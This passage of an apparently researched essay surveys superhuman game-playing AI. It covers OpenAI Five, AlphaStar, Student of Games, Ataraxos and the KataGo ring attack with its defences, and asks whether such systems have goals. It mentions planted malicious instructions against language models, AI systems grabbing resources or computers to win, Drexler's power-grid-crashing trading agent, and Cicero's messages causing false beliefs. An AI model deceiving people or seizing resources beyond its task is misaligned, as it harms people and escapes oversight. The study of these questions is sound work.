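| Ataraxos | None | A purpose-built simulator; separate networks for arranging and moving pieces |

People outside the laboratories did some of the work. Valve, which makes Dota 2, had developed it for over a decade, and the game's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI could use the existing game as its simulator.

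### Interfaces and restrictions

Human Dota 2 players look at a screen, but OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, including the position and health of every visible unit. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and rendering every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They tried to include only information that a human player could get, but the program received all of it at once, while a person has to click around the map to find it. The program also reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical human, who takes about 250.

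OpenAI also simplified the game. The system supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The world champions had won their title in the full game and lost to OpenAI Five in this reduced version. The limits on heroes and items applied to both teams, but they probably hurt the champions more, because the champions could not use what they knew about the other 100 heroes.

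AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II, with all three races. It also received lists of units instead of an image, but Vinyals and colleagues made it move a camera around the map, as people do, and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. Without a cap, a program can win battles by acting faster than any person could, and those wins would be little evidence of good strategy. During training, the network that predicted the winner could see the opponent's hidden units, an advantage no person has, which made its predictions more useful for teaching the policy.

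### Changing OpenAI Five during training

OpenAI changed its network repeatedly during ten months of training, and Valve updated the game. Restarting training each time would have cost too much, so the engineers transferred what the old network had learned into a new one, a process they called *surgery*.

The simplest case is making a layer of the network larger. Suppose a layer produces a list of numbers $y$, and the next layer turns it into $z = W_2 y + B_2$. The engineers add new units, $y'$, with random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero:

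$$z = W_2 y + 0 \cdot y' + B_2.$$

The larger network produces the same output as the old one, so it plays exactly as well, and further training can then adjust the zeros. If the outgoing weights were random too, they would add noise to the program's decisions, and the large corrections that followed could destroy what it had learned. When the game itself changed, the engineers sometimes had to settle for an approximate match.

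OpenAI performed more than twenty of these operations. One in August 2018 doubled the memory size and increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Others added new items, new observations and the ability to pay to bring a dead hero back. OpenAI moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG.

Afterwards OpenAI trained the final design again from scratch, in a run called Rerun. It took two months and a fifth of the original's computing, and still produced a stronger player. Much of the original computing had therefore gone into working out the design. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. When the rules of Dota 2 changed, the engineers adapted the system, and the network then learned the new version of the game through more training.

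### Reinforcement learning as a way to build components

This inventory suggests that superhuman competitors are products of research and development aimed at one task, as the AI services model predicts. Drexler makes this argument for reinforcement learning in particular. He accepts that the method can train a single opaque network to do a difficult task from rewards alone, but he questions whether training on more and more tasks would eventually yield one system that does everything. He asks what inputs, outputs and objective would suit conversation, driving and AI research all at once. When he wrote, researchers were finding it hard to transfer learning even between similar video games.

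Drexler expects developers to get better results by training components in depth and combining them. For example, a self-driving car needs to predict that a child will chase a ball, which happens rarely on roads but often in playgrounds. A component that learned about people in many settings would work better in the car than one trained only on driving. He therefore regards reinforcement learning as a tool for making services, not as a sign that "omnicompetent black-box AI" is coming.

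The game-playing systems fit this description, but they are weak evidence for it. Their developers set out to build systems that played one game, so they would probably have built narrow systems even if a general one was possible. Drexler's doubts about training one system for many tasks also look weaker now that a single language model can converse, write programs and play board games.

### Less work for each new game

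Each program from AlphaGo to MuZero needed less game-specific work than the one before, but none of them could play poker.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined AlphaZero's approach with the regret-based methods from poker. The program grows a search tree from the current position, as AlphaZero does, but chooses moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, so it also works when information is hidden. The same algorithm played chess, Go, two-player no-limit poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive across London. It narrowly beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, and won 55% of its games against the best earlier Scotland Yard program.

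Student of Games was more general than AlphaZero but much weaker at Go, winning only 2 of 400 games against it even with twice as many search simulations per move. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden. They also used some knowledge of poker to cut about 20,000 possible actions to four or five. The program has to list every hidden situation that fits what both players can see, which is impossible in a game with as much hidden information as Stratego. Student of Games used one algorithm for four games but needed a separate training run for each.

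*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes two versions of a program for Generals.io, which show more clearly what replaced human knowledge. For the first version, Straka downloaded 347,000 human games and kept the 16,320 most useful for imitation. He then trained the program against a small pool of its past versions, with extra rewards for holding more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. It reached the top 25 on the public ladder but won only about 10% of its games against the very best humans.

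The first version's simulator ran about 3,500 steps per second. Straka rewrote it to run about 50 million per second on a graphics chip, then dropped the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of opponents. With more experience, the program could learn from wins and losses alone, and in a test the extra rewards now made it worse. The second version reached first place after seven days of training on four chips. Straka still chose by hand which facts about the hidden parts of the map the program would remember.

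For Ataraxos, the Stratego AI described in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) wrote a simulator that makes about 10 million moves per second on one chip. Their paper has five authors, compared with 25 for OpenAI Five's, and they estimate that earlier work on Stratego involved dozens of researchers. Ataraxos also cost far less to train than DeepNash.

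Developers of the newest programs therefore spend less effort on how to play and more on making the game run fast, which is still work specific to each game. Sokota and colleagues think their methods could now help with many strategic problems, as long as someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

People were already arguing about this trend in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson thought strong AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which a whole market of companies would supply, making it hard for one project to pull far ahead.

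Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence against this. The program got better after DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. It also had a simpler design than its predecessors and did not depend on components from a wider market. Within two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but he thought the speed of the change still counted as evidence.

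Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience with software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. One impressive tool could therefore provide little evidence about whether a few such tools would ever be enough for most tasks in an economy.

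The main question is whether simple methods keep replacing complicated ones as tasks get broader. The evidence from games supports Yudkowsky, since the Stratego and Generals.io programs became stronger as their developers removed special-purpose components. But all of these games have exact rules, and Hanson's claim was about the whole economy. General-purpose language models are more direct evidence about that claim than any Go program, and they support Yudkowsky's view that one design can cover many fields. His suggestion that a single laboratory might keep a method to itself has held up less well. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code, but its papers gave enough detail for others to rebuild the program. *Learning to Play* lists several open versions of the self-play method, including one from the Chinese company Tencent and a scaled-down one that students wrote for a course project.

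Drexler's position does not depend on who was right, because a simple, general training method can still produce a separate player for each game, and it makes each player less work to build.

### Programs that write the players

Since 2025, AI systems have started to do the part of the work that remained. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model build game-playing programs in four steps:

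1. The system plays a few games at random and records what happens.
2. The language model reads the rules in plain English, along with these records, and writes a simulator of the game in Python.
3. Automatic tests compare the simulator with the recorded games. The language model receives any errors and corrects its code, until every test passes or its budget runs out.
4. An ordinary search algorithm uses the finished simulator to choose moves.

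For games with hidden information, the language model also writes code that guesses the hidden part of the position. It can also write several formulas for judging positions, and a tournament determines the best one. Lehrach and colleagues tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have read about them. The resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model choosing its own moves, in nine of the ten.

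In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), all the experiments together cost about $2 in fees, and a player built this way beat the same language model playing directly 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to smaller models. These contests are much easier than a match against a human champion. The tests also cover only situations from the recorded games, so a simulator can pass them all and still be wrong about a position that a good opponent would reach.

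Another project automates research on the training methods. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system that modifies code with a language model, tests the result and keeps the better versions. Here the code was an algorithm for solving games, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, and the system tested each version by measuring how exploitable its strategies were in a set of small games.

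### A service or a general agent?

Drexler argues that developing a service and providing it are separate tasks, and that both can have clear limits. These projects closely match that part of his services model. Lehrach's language model is done once it has written the code, and the resulting player can only play one game. People can inspect, test or replace either one.

The builder, however, is a general-purpose model that can do the same for many games and plenty of other things. Drexler's model allows for such broad knowledge, so breadth alone does not make the builder an open-ended agent. It matters more who chooses its tasks and whether it carries an aim from one task to the next. In Lehrach's experiments, people chose the games, how to measure success and when to stop.

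*CodeClash* (2025) comes closer to the disputed case. In this benchmark, language models write programs that compete over many rounds, for example for resources or profit. Between rounds, each model can revise its program in any way. Each model therefore runs a *development loop*, the cycle of testing a system, finding its faults and improving it, while its rivals do the same. The model keeps no information from earlier rounds except what it has written into its files.

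The competing programs need no aim beyond the current round, but the model revising them is trying to succeed in the whole tournament. It could reasonably use one round to test a risky idea and leave itself a note about the result. People still set the model's aim and decided when the tournament would end. In the earlier systems, the human developers had the longer-term aim. An AI system that takes over development can take on that aim too, and how far it then extends depends on the instructions.

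Drexler warns that the separation between developer, training system and product can disappear. He gives the example of a learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts. It might profit by betting against a company's shares and then crashing a power grid. A firm that told a model to keep improving its trading programs, with no end date and no limit on methods, would be building something very similar, even if each program lasted only a day.

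## Do the victories hold against opponents who search for weaknesses?

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. It is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

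### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than by self-play, and only on the attacker's own moves. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker began to win, and later let KataGo search more.

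Their first attacker relied on a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules that KataGo used, which are common in computer Go, an area does not count as a player's territory if it contains any enemy stones, even ones that player could easily capture. The attacker secured a small corner and left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, then the attacker passed and won on points. Human players would normally agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have won. The trick worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

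Researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and this one wins under ordinary human scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. AlphaGo had a milder form of this problem in the game it lost to Lee Sedol, when its value network's estimate took eight moves to reflect a mistake.

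KataGo loses to the attacker less often when it searches more, but it still loses most games. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% when it ran a million, and 72% when it ran ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the attacker should win none. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked on the study, learned the method from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer assistance. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

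### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

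Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. They therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

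| Defended program | Attacker | Simulations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more ring positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
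| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all but the last attacker in the series, and the separately trained attacker rarely won once KataGo searched more. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much computing as KataGo. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in size or in the stones inside that a human would hardly notice. Novices can learn to defend against these attacks from a simple explanation.

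In the stranger attack, which used no ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then had to recapture one. The rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with the rule and received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes much less computing than finding new ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Methods that find weaknesses with less computing would therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly without training an attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies attack-and-defence training to language models and reports that the models became better at resisting malicious instructions planted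 in their input, although the attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies.

In the final version of their Go study, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still found no defence that withstood a newly trained attacker. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but it rates them only by games between KataGo networks, so the higher ratings do not show whether the new networks still misjudge rings of stones.

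### Average strength and worst-case strength

Let $w(\pi,\sigma)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$, and let $D$ be the mix of opponents that it meets. Its average strength and its worst-case strength are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\,[\,w(\pi,\sigma)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\sigma} w(\pi,\sigma).$$

If a program always beats 999 of its 1,000 opponents and always loses to the other one, its average win rate is 99.9% and its worst-case win rate is zero. The average predicts future results well only while the mix of opponents stays the same. Once the other 999 learn how the winning opponent beats the program, the average could fall to zero even if the program doesn't change.

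An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the worst-case opponent, and some idealised forms of self-play are certain to reach one. The vision transformer's failure suggests that KataGo's type of network did not cause the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. Self-play could preserve this mistake. Suppose a ring appears in a training game. Both sides use the same network, which rates the ring as safe, so the side that could capture it has no reason to try. The ring survives, its owner probably wins, and the result seems to confirm that the ring was safe. Further training on such games makes the program better at ordinary positions without correcting the error.

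An attacker trained to break this pattern can do so because it doesn't need to play well in general. AlphaStar's exploiters had the same role. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with a varied population of opponents, or the equilibrium methods used for Stratego, might remove such weaknesses from Go programs too. But testing can only show that a program is at least as exploitable as the best attack found so far, so a program may still have weaknesses even if nobody has found an attack.

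### The OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier bot that played one-on-one Dota 2, but did not know whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. Berner and colleagues report that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. They counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

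Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. One team won ten, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Luck cannot explain the ten wins, because a team winning at the average rate of 0.6% would need about 1,700 games to win that many, and GamesBeat reports that the most persistent player spent less than 30 hours in the Arena.

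OpenAI had turned learning off, so every team faced the same system. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes how teams repeated whatever had worked best for them. The first human win came only after about 459 games.

*Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody had found the kind of easily executed exploit that works against hand-written bots. The list of winners supports this. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat the system, 63% of them in Dota 2's highest rank. If a simple trick had existed, weaker players could have copied it, as they can in Go. The team with ten wins had probably found an approach that worked repeatedly but took great skill.

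The Arena was a much easier test than the one KataGo failed. People had four days and could learn only by playing full games, while the attacker in Go trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics chip. KataGo had also been public for years, and many professionals had used it, before anyone is known to have exploited the ring.

### AlphaStar's repeated mistakes

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to none each. Komincz won a rematch in January 2019 against a new version that had to move a camera around the map. He kept harassing AlphaStar's base with a flying transport, and AlphaStar responded the same way every time. A participant in the StarCraft forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* pointed out that Komincz exploited this consistency.

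Korzekwa considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). The camera may have made the game harder for AlphaStar, the new version had trained for only seven days instead of fourteen, or AlphaStar may have had obvious weaknesses all along. Korzekwa favours the first two but thinks the third is hard to dismiss, because versions that played on the public ladder months later made similar mistakes. They trapped themselves inside their own bases and kept using tactics that were failing. When DeepMind announced the matches, it had said that league training finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong".

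The league did fix some weaknesses. Wünsch showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall (*We spoke to Google about their AI*). Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, gave much of the credit to the exploiters, which had taken advantage of imperfect walls during training.

AlphaStar still had other weaknesses. Commenters in the forum discussion *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* describe an event where a later version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. In the game it lost, AlphaStar left its bases open and kept building units suited to stopping an early attack, even as Serral's late-game army destroyed them. One commenter says that a streamer at the same event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar and had largely figured out how it played by the end. These are informal accounts of a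 few games, but they fit the rough consensus reported in Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019) that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won through excellent control of its units.

### Learning during play and persistent goals

KataGo could not detect that someone was exploiting it. It kept no record of earlier games, so it rated the fiftieth ring of stones as safe as the first. During a game, its only warning was a fall in its predicted chance of winning, and the attack worked by keeping that prediction too high. The repairs came from KataGo's developers, who added positions to its training after the attack was published, and the next version played differently.

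The attacker had no persistent goal either. Its training rewarded it for winning the current game against KataGo. Wang and colleagues had the longer-term aim. They chose the target, patched the first weakness and trained a new attacker to find another.

A persistent goal alone would not have protected KataGo from the ring attack. Suppose it played 100 games against someone who knew the attack, and its objective was to win as many of the 100 as possible. If its network stayed fixed and it remembered nothing between games, it would still rate the ring as safe and lose just as often.

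Suppose instead that KataGo had no goal beyond the current game, but its network updated after each loss. It might still soon start to rate rings as dangerous and avoid them. Libratus's overnight repairs worked roughly like this, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. But the updates would have to teach a general lesson. KataGo trained on many ring positions and still lost to slightly different ones, so a few more losses would probably not have been enough. Learning during play would also let an opponent teach the program a bad habit by losing some games on purpose.

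A persistent goal becomes useful once a program can learn, because it can lead the program to experiment. Suppose trying an unfamiliar defence would lower the program's chance of winning today's game by 5 percentage points, but has a one-in-four chance of raising its chance of winning each of the next 20 games by 10 points. On average, the program would lose 0.05 of a win today and gain half a win later. It would try the defence only if its goal included the later games.

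Developers can usually get the same benefit by trying the defence in practice games, where losing does almost no harm. The persistent goal would matter most when practice is a poor substitute for the real contest and the program has to experiment on its actual opponent.

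## Does a system trained to win a game have a goal?

Whether AlphaGo was trying to win depends on what counts as having a goal. DeepMind's developers wrote a training objective that rewarded winning, but that objective is separate from the trained program and doesn't establish that the program itself had a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what having a goal requires, and a chess or Go program easily meets some and fails others.

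### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*. For example, a spectator who knows nothing about a strong chess program's code can predict that it will capture an undefended queen, because the capture helps it win. Working through the program's calculations would usually give the same prediction with far more effort.

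Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, gives a related account in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program does this on the board, steering towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside the program.

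Whether a game-playing system has a goal depends on which obstacles it must respond to. A chess program can respond to any legal move, but it does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it. Soares expects that long tasks in the real world will require systems that pursue what they want despite a much wider range of obstacles. He also thinks a system can end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. For example, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented birth control.

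A goal can be defined so loosely that every system has one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that coherent choices do not imply goal-directedness. An agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. But so does a program that resigns every game on its first move, if the function gives 1 to resigning immediately and 0 to everything else. Every behaviour fits some utility function, so we learn nothing about a chess program by finding one that fits it.

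### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. Any system can be described as having the goal of taking the actions it takes, so the paper considers goals for other things, such as the final position on a board.

The method starts with a proposed utility function $U$ and a family of imaginary players who pursue it with different amounts of skill, $\beta$. For a single decision, such a player chooses action $a$ with probability

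$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always picks the best action. In a longer task, $U(a)$ becomes the expected result of the action, allowing for the choices that come later. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, finds the imaginary player that best predicts the real system and compares it with random guessing:

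$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big],$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary player that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure detects steering in either direction.

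Larger problems allow higher scores. With 250 legal moves at each of about 75 turns, a Go program could score up to $75 \ln 250$, or about 414, if every turn had a single best move and the program always played it. Harder goals also allow higher scores. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that a perfect player's score fell as they enlarged the area it had to reach, because more ways of behaving would reach it by accident. Beating Lee Sedol is therefore better evidence of steering than beating a beginner.

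MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems, and that the result depends heavily on what one measures. AlphaGo could win the series in Seoul, for example, only by winning games, so its moves would look directed at winning the series as well as the game. To separate the two aims, a tester would need a case in which they conflict, such as a chance to lose one game deliberately and gain an advantage in the next two.

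*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects the idea of an objective measure of goal-directedness, arguing that such a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but people can still check a statement such as "this program steers towards winning positions against human opponents", because it specifies the outcome and the conditions.

### Changing the world to see what the system does

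*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. Nobody thinks a rock that blocks a pipe is trying to stop the water, and the rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their example is another mouse, on ice. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the experimenters change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent by this definition.

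Most trained game programs fail this test. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different consequences. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

If the organisers of a Go match reversed the scoring so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's policy network, used alone, would keep building territory and lose. The full program might do somewhat better if its developers corrected the scoring rule in its search, because it would then pick the right winner in the quick games it plays out to the end. But its value network would still rate large territories as good, so the program would probably need retraining to adapt fully.

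Drexler also separates the training process from its product, though he uses the word "agent" the other way round. He calls many trained products agents and says the reinforcement-learning system that makes them is not a reward-seeking agent. The disagreement is largely about wording, because on both accounts the ability to adjust to a new objective belongs mostly to the development process.

### Plans inside the networks

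Shah considered AlphaGo goal-directed when it used its tree search, because the search chooses moves for their consequences. He did not consider its networks goal-directed by themselves, even though they could beat most people. By that reasoning, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar would probably not count as goal-directed either, because they do not search during play. Researchers have since found that some networks learn to look ahead without any search code.

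Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built on AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network with search switched off. Even without search, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one could not. Each puzzle's solution consists of a winning move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

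The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the list for one square with the list from a slightly altered position and measured the effect. In one of the later layers, doing this to the square where the follow-up move would land typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the list for even the most sensitive unrelated square had a much smaller effect. A simple separate model could also predict the follow-up move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

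A network can find a winning move and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) presents 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers chose the winning move but its final output chose another. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. It solved 71.7% of these puzzles when its internal numbers were adjusted to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice. The training objective does not explain the failures, because Leela trains its network to match the results of search, and in these positions a search of that kind put an average of 93% of its visits on the winning move.

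This fits Soares's point about what training produces. The network learned to play cautiously because caution usually helps it win, and it still plays cautiously when doing so makes it lose. The full program finds the winning moves again if it is given enough search.

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no built-in search or model of the game. The researchers could read from the network's memory where it would later push each box. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

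Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, and in a similar test it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, so the plans were guiding the agent's moves.

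Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They identified 59 parts of its memory that store future paths. Erasing the information those parts had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 parts lowered it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board when the researchers strengthened the connections that extend a path.

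Nobody has traced plans in this detail inside AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, but Shah's distinction between a program that searches and a network running without search now looks like a difference of degree. All the plans researchers have found in the networks they have studied concern the board. A plan to push a box left is good evidence that the network steers within the puzzle, but it is not evidence of any aim beyond the puzzle.

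### The argument over chess programs

The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to *The Problem*, a MIRI essay that uses chess programs to illustrate how relentlessly an AI might pursue an end. The post points out that a chess program gets no reward for winning after training. It does not set traps for weak players, look for more games to win or protest if the opponent makes an illegal move. "Trying to win" describes its moves on the board well, but many goals would produce the same moves, and only a few of those goals would look like trying to win in the wider world. Training on chess has no way to favour those few, and any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would be wasted.

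A MIRI researcher who had worked on the essay replied that nobody there believes a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. The researcher said that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because "they have a very small action space". Someone could list every possible output in advance and confirm that none would hurt anybody, which nobody can do for a general system. The essay used chess only to show that machines can outperform people at a mental task and can keep pursuing one goal over a long game.

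The post's author answered that how narrow the training is matters more than how many outputs the system has. A language model trained to play chess has a huge range of outputs, but the author would not expect it to develop a desire to win that showed up outside chess.

Some existing game-playing systems are more complex than the ones in this dispute. AlphaStar had too many possible actions to list, but it was no more dangerous than a chess program because every action was a command in StarCraft II. Cicero sent messages to real people, and some of those messages caused false beliefs. What a system's outputs can affect therefore seems more important than how many possible outputs it has. The researcher is right that a harmless system can still steer towards an end, and the post's author is right that steering on a board is poor evidence of what the same program would do elsewhere. They would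 disagree less if each said where the goal is supposed to apply.

### Rewards and resources

Drexler argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that guides training, not something the trained program values. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, scores from different games could not be directly added together, so researchers had to keep rescaling them for the agents to learn from every game. Training also pools the experience of many copies of a program, including moves that lower one copy's reward but help train the network. OpenAI Five received more reward for destroying a barracks early in the game than for winning, but it would be odd to conclude that it cared more about barracks than about victory.

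Drexler's argument about resources starts from two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler uses the first claim to limit the second. If any goal is possible, a superhuman system can have a goal that ends within the hour, and resources that would help only next year are useless to it. Developers can also train a system not to waste effort planning beyond its task.

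Marvin Minsky's remark about turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery is the standard warning against relying on a narrow goal. The warning depends on the goal being to play the "best possible" chess, because another computer could always help a system play slightly better. The goal of winning one game before the clock runs out gives a system far less reason to expand.

A goal that ends with the game may still give a system some reason to acquire resources. KataGo lost to the ring attack less often when it searched more, so a program in its position that could take over more computers during the game would have a reason to do so, even if nothing after the game counted. Only resources that helped before the game ended would be worth taking. KataGo took over no computers because it could only place stones.

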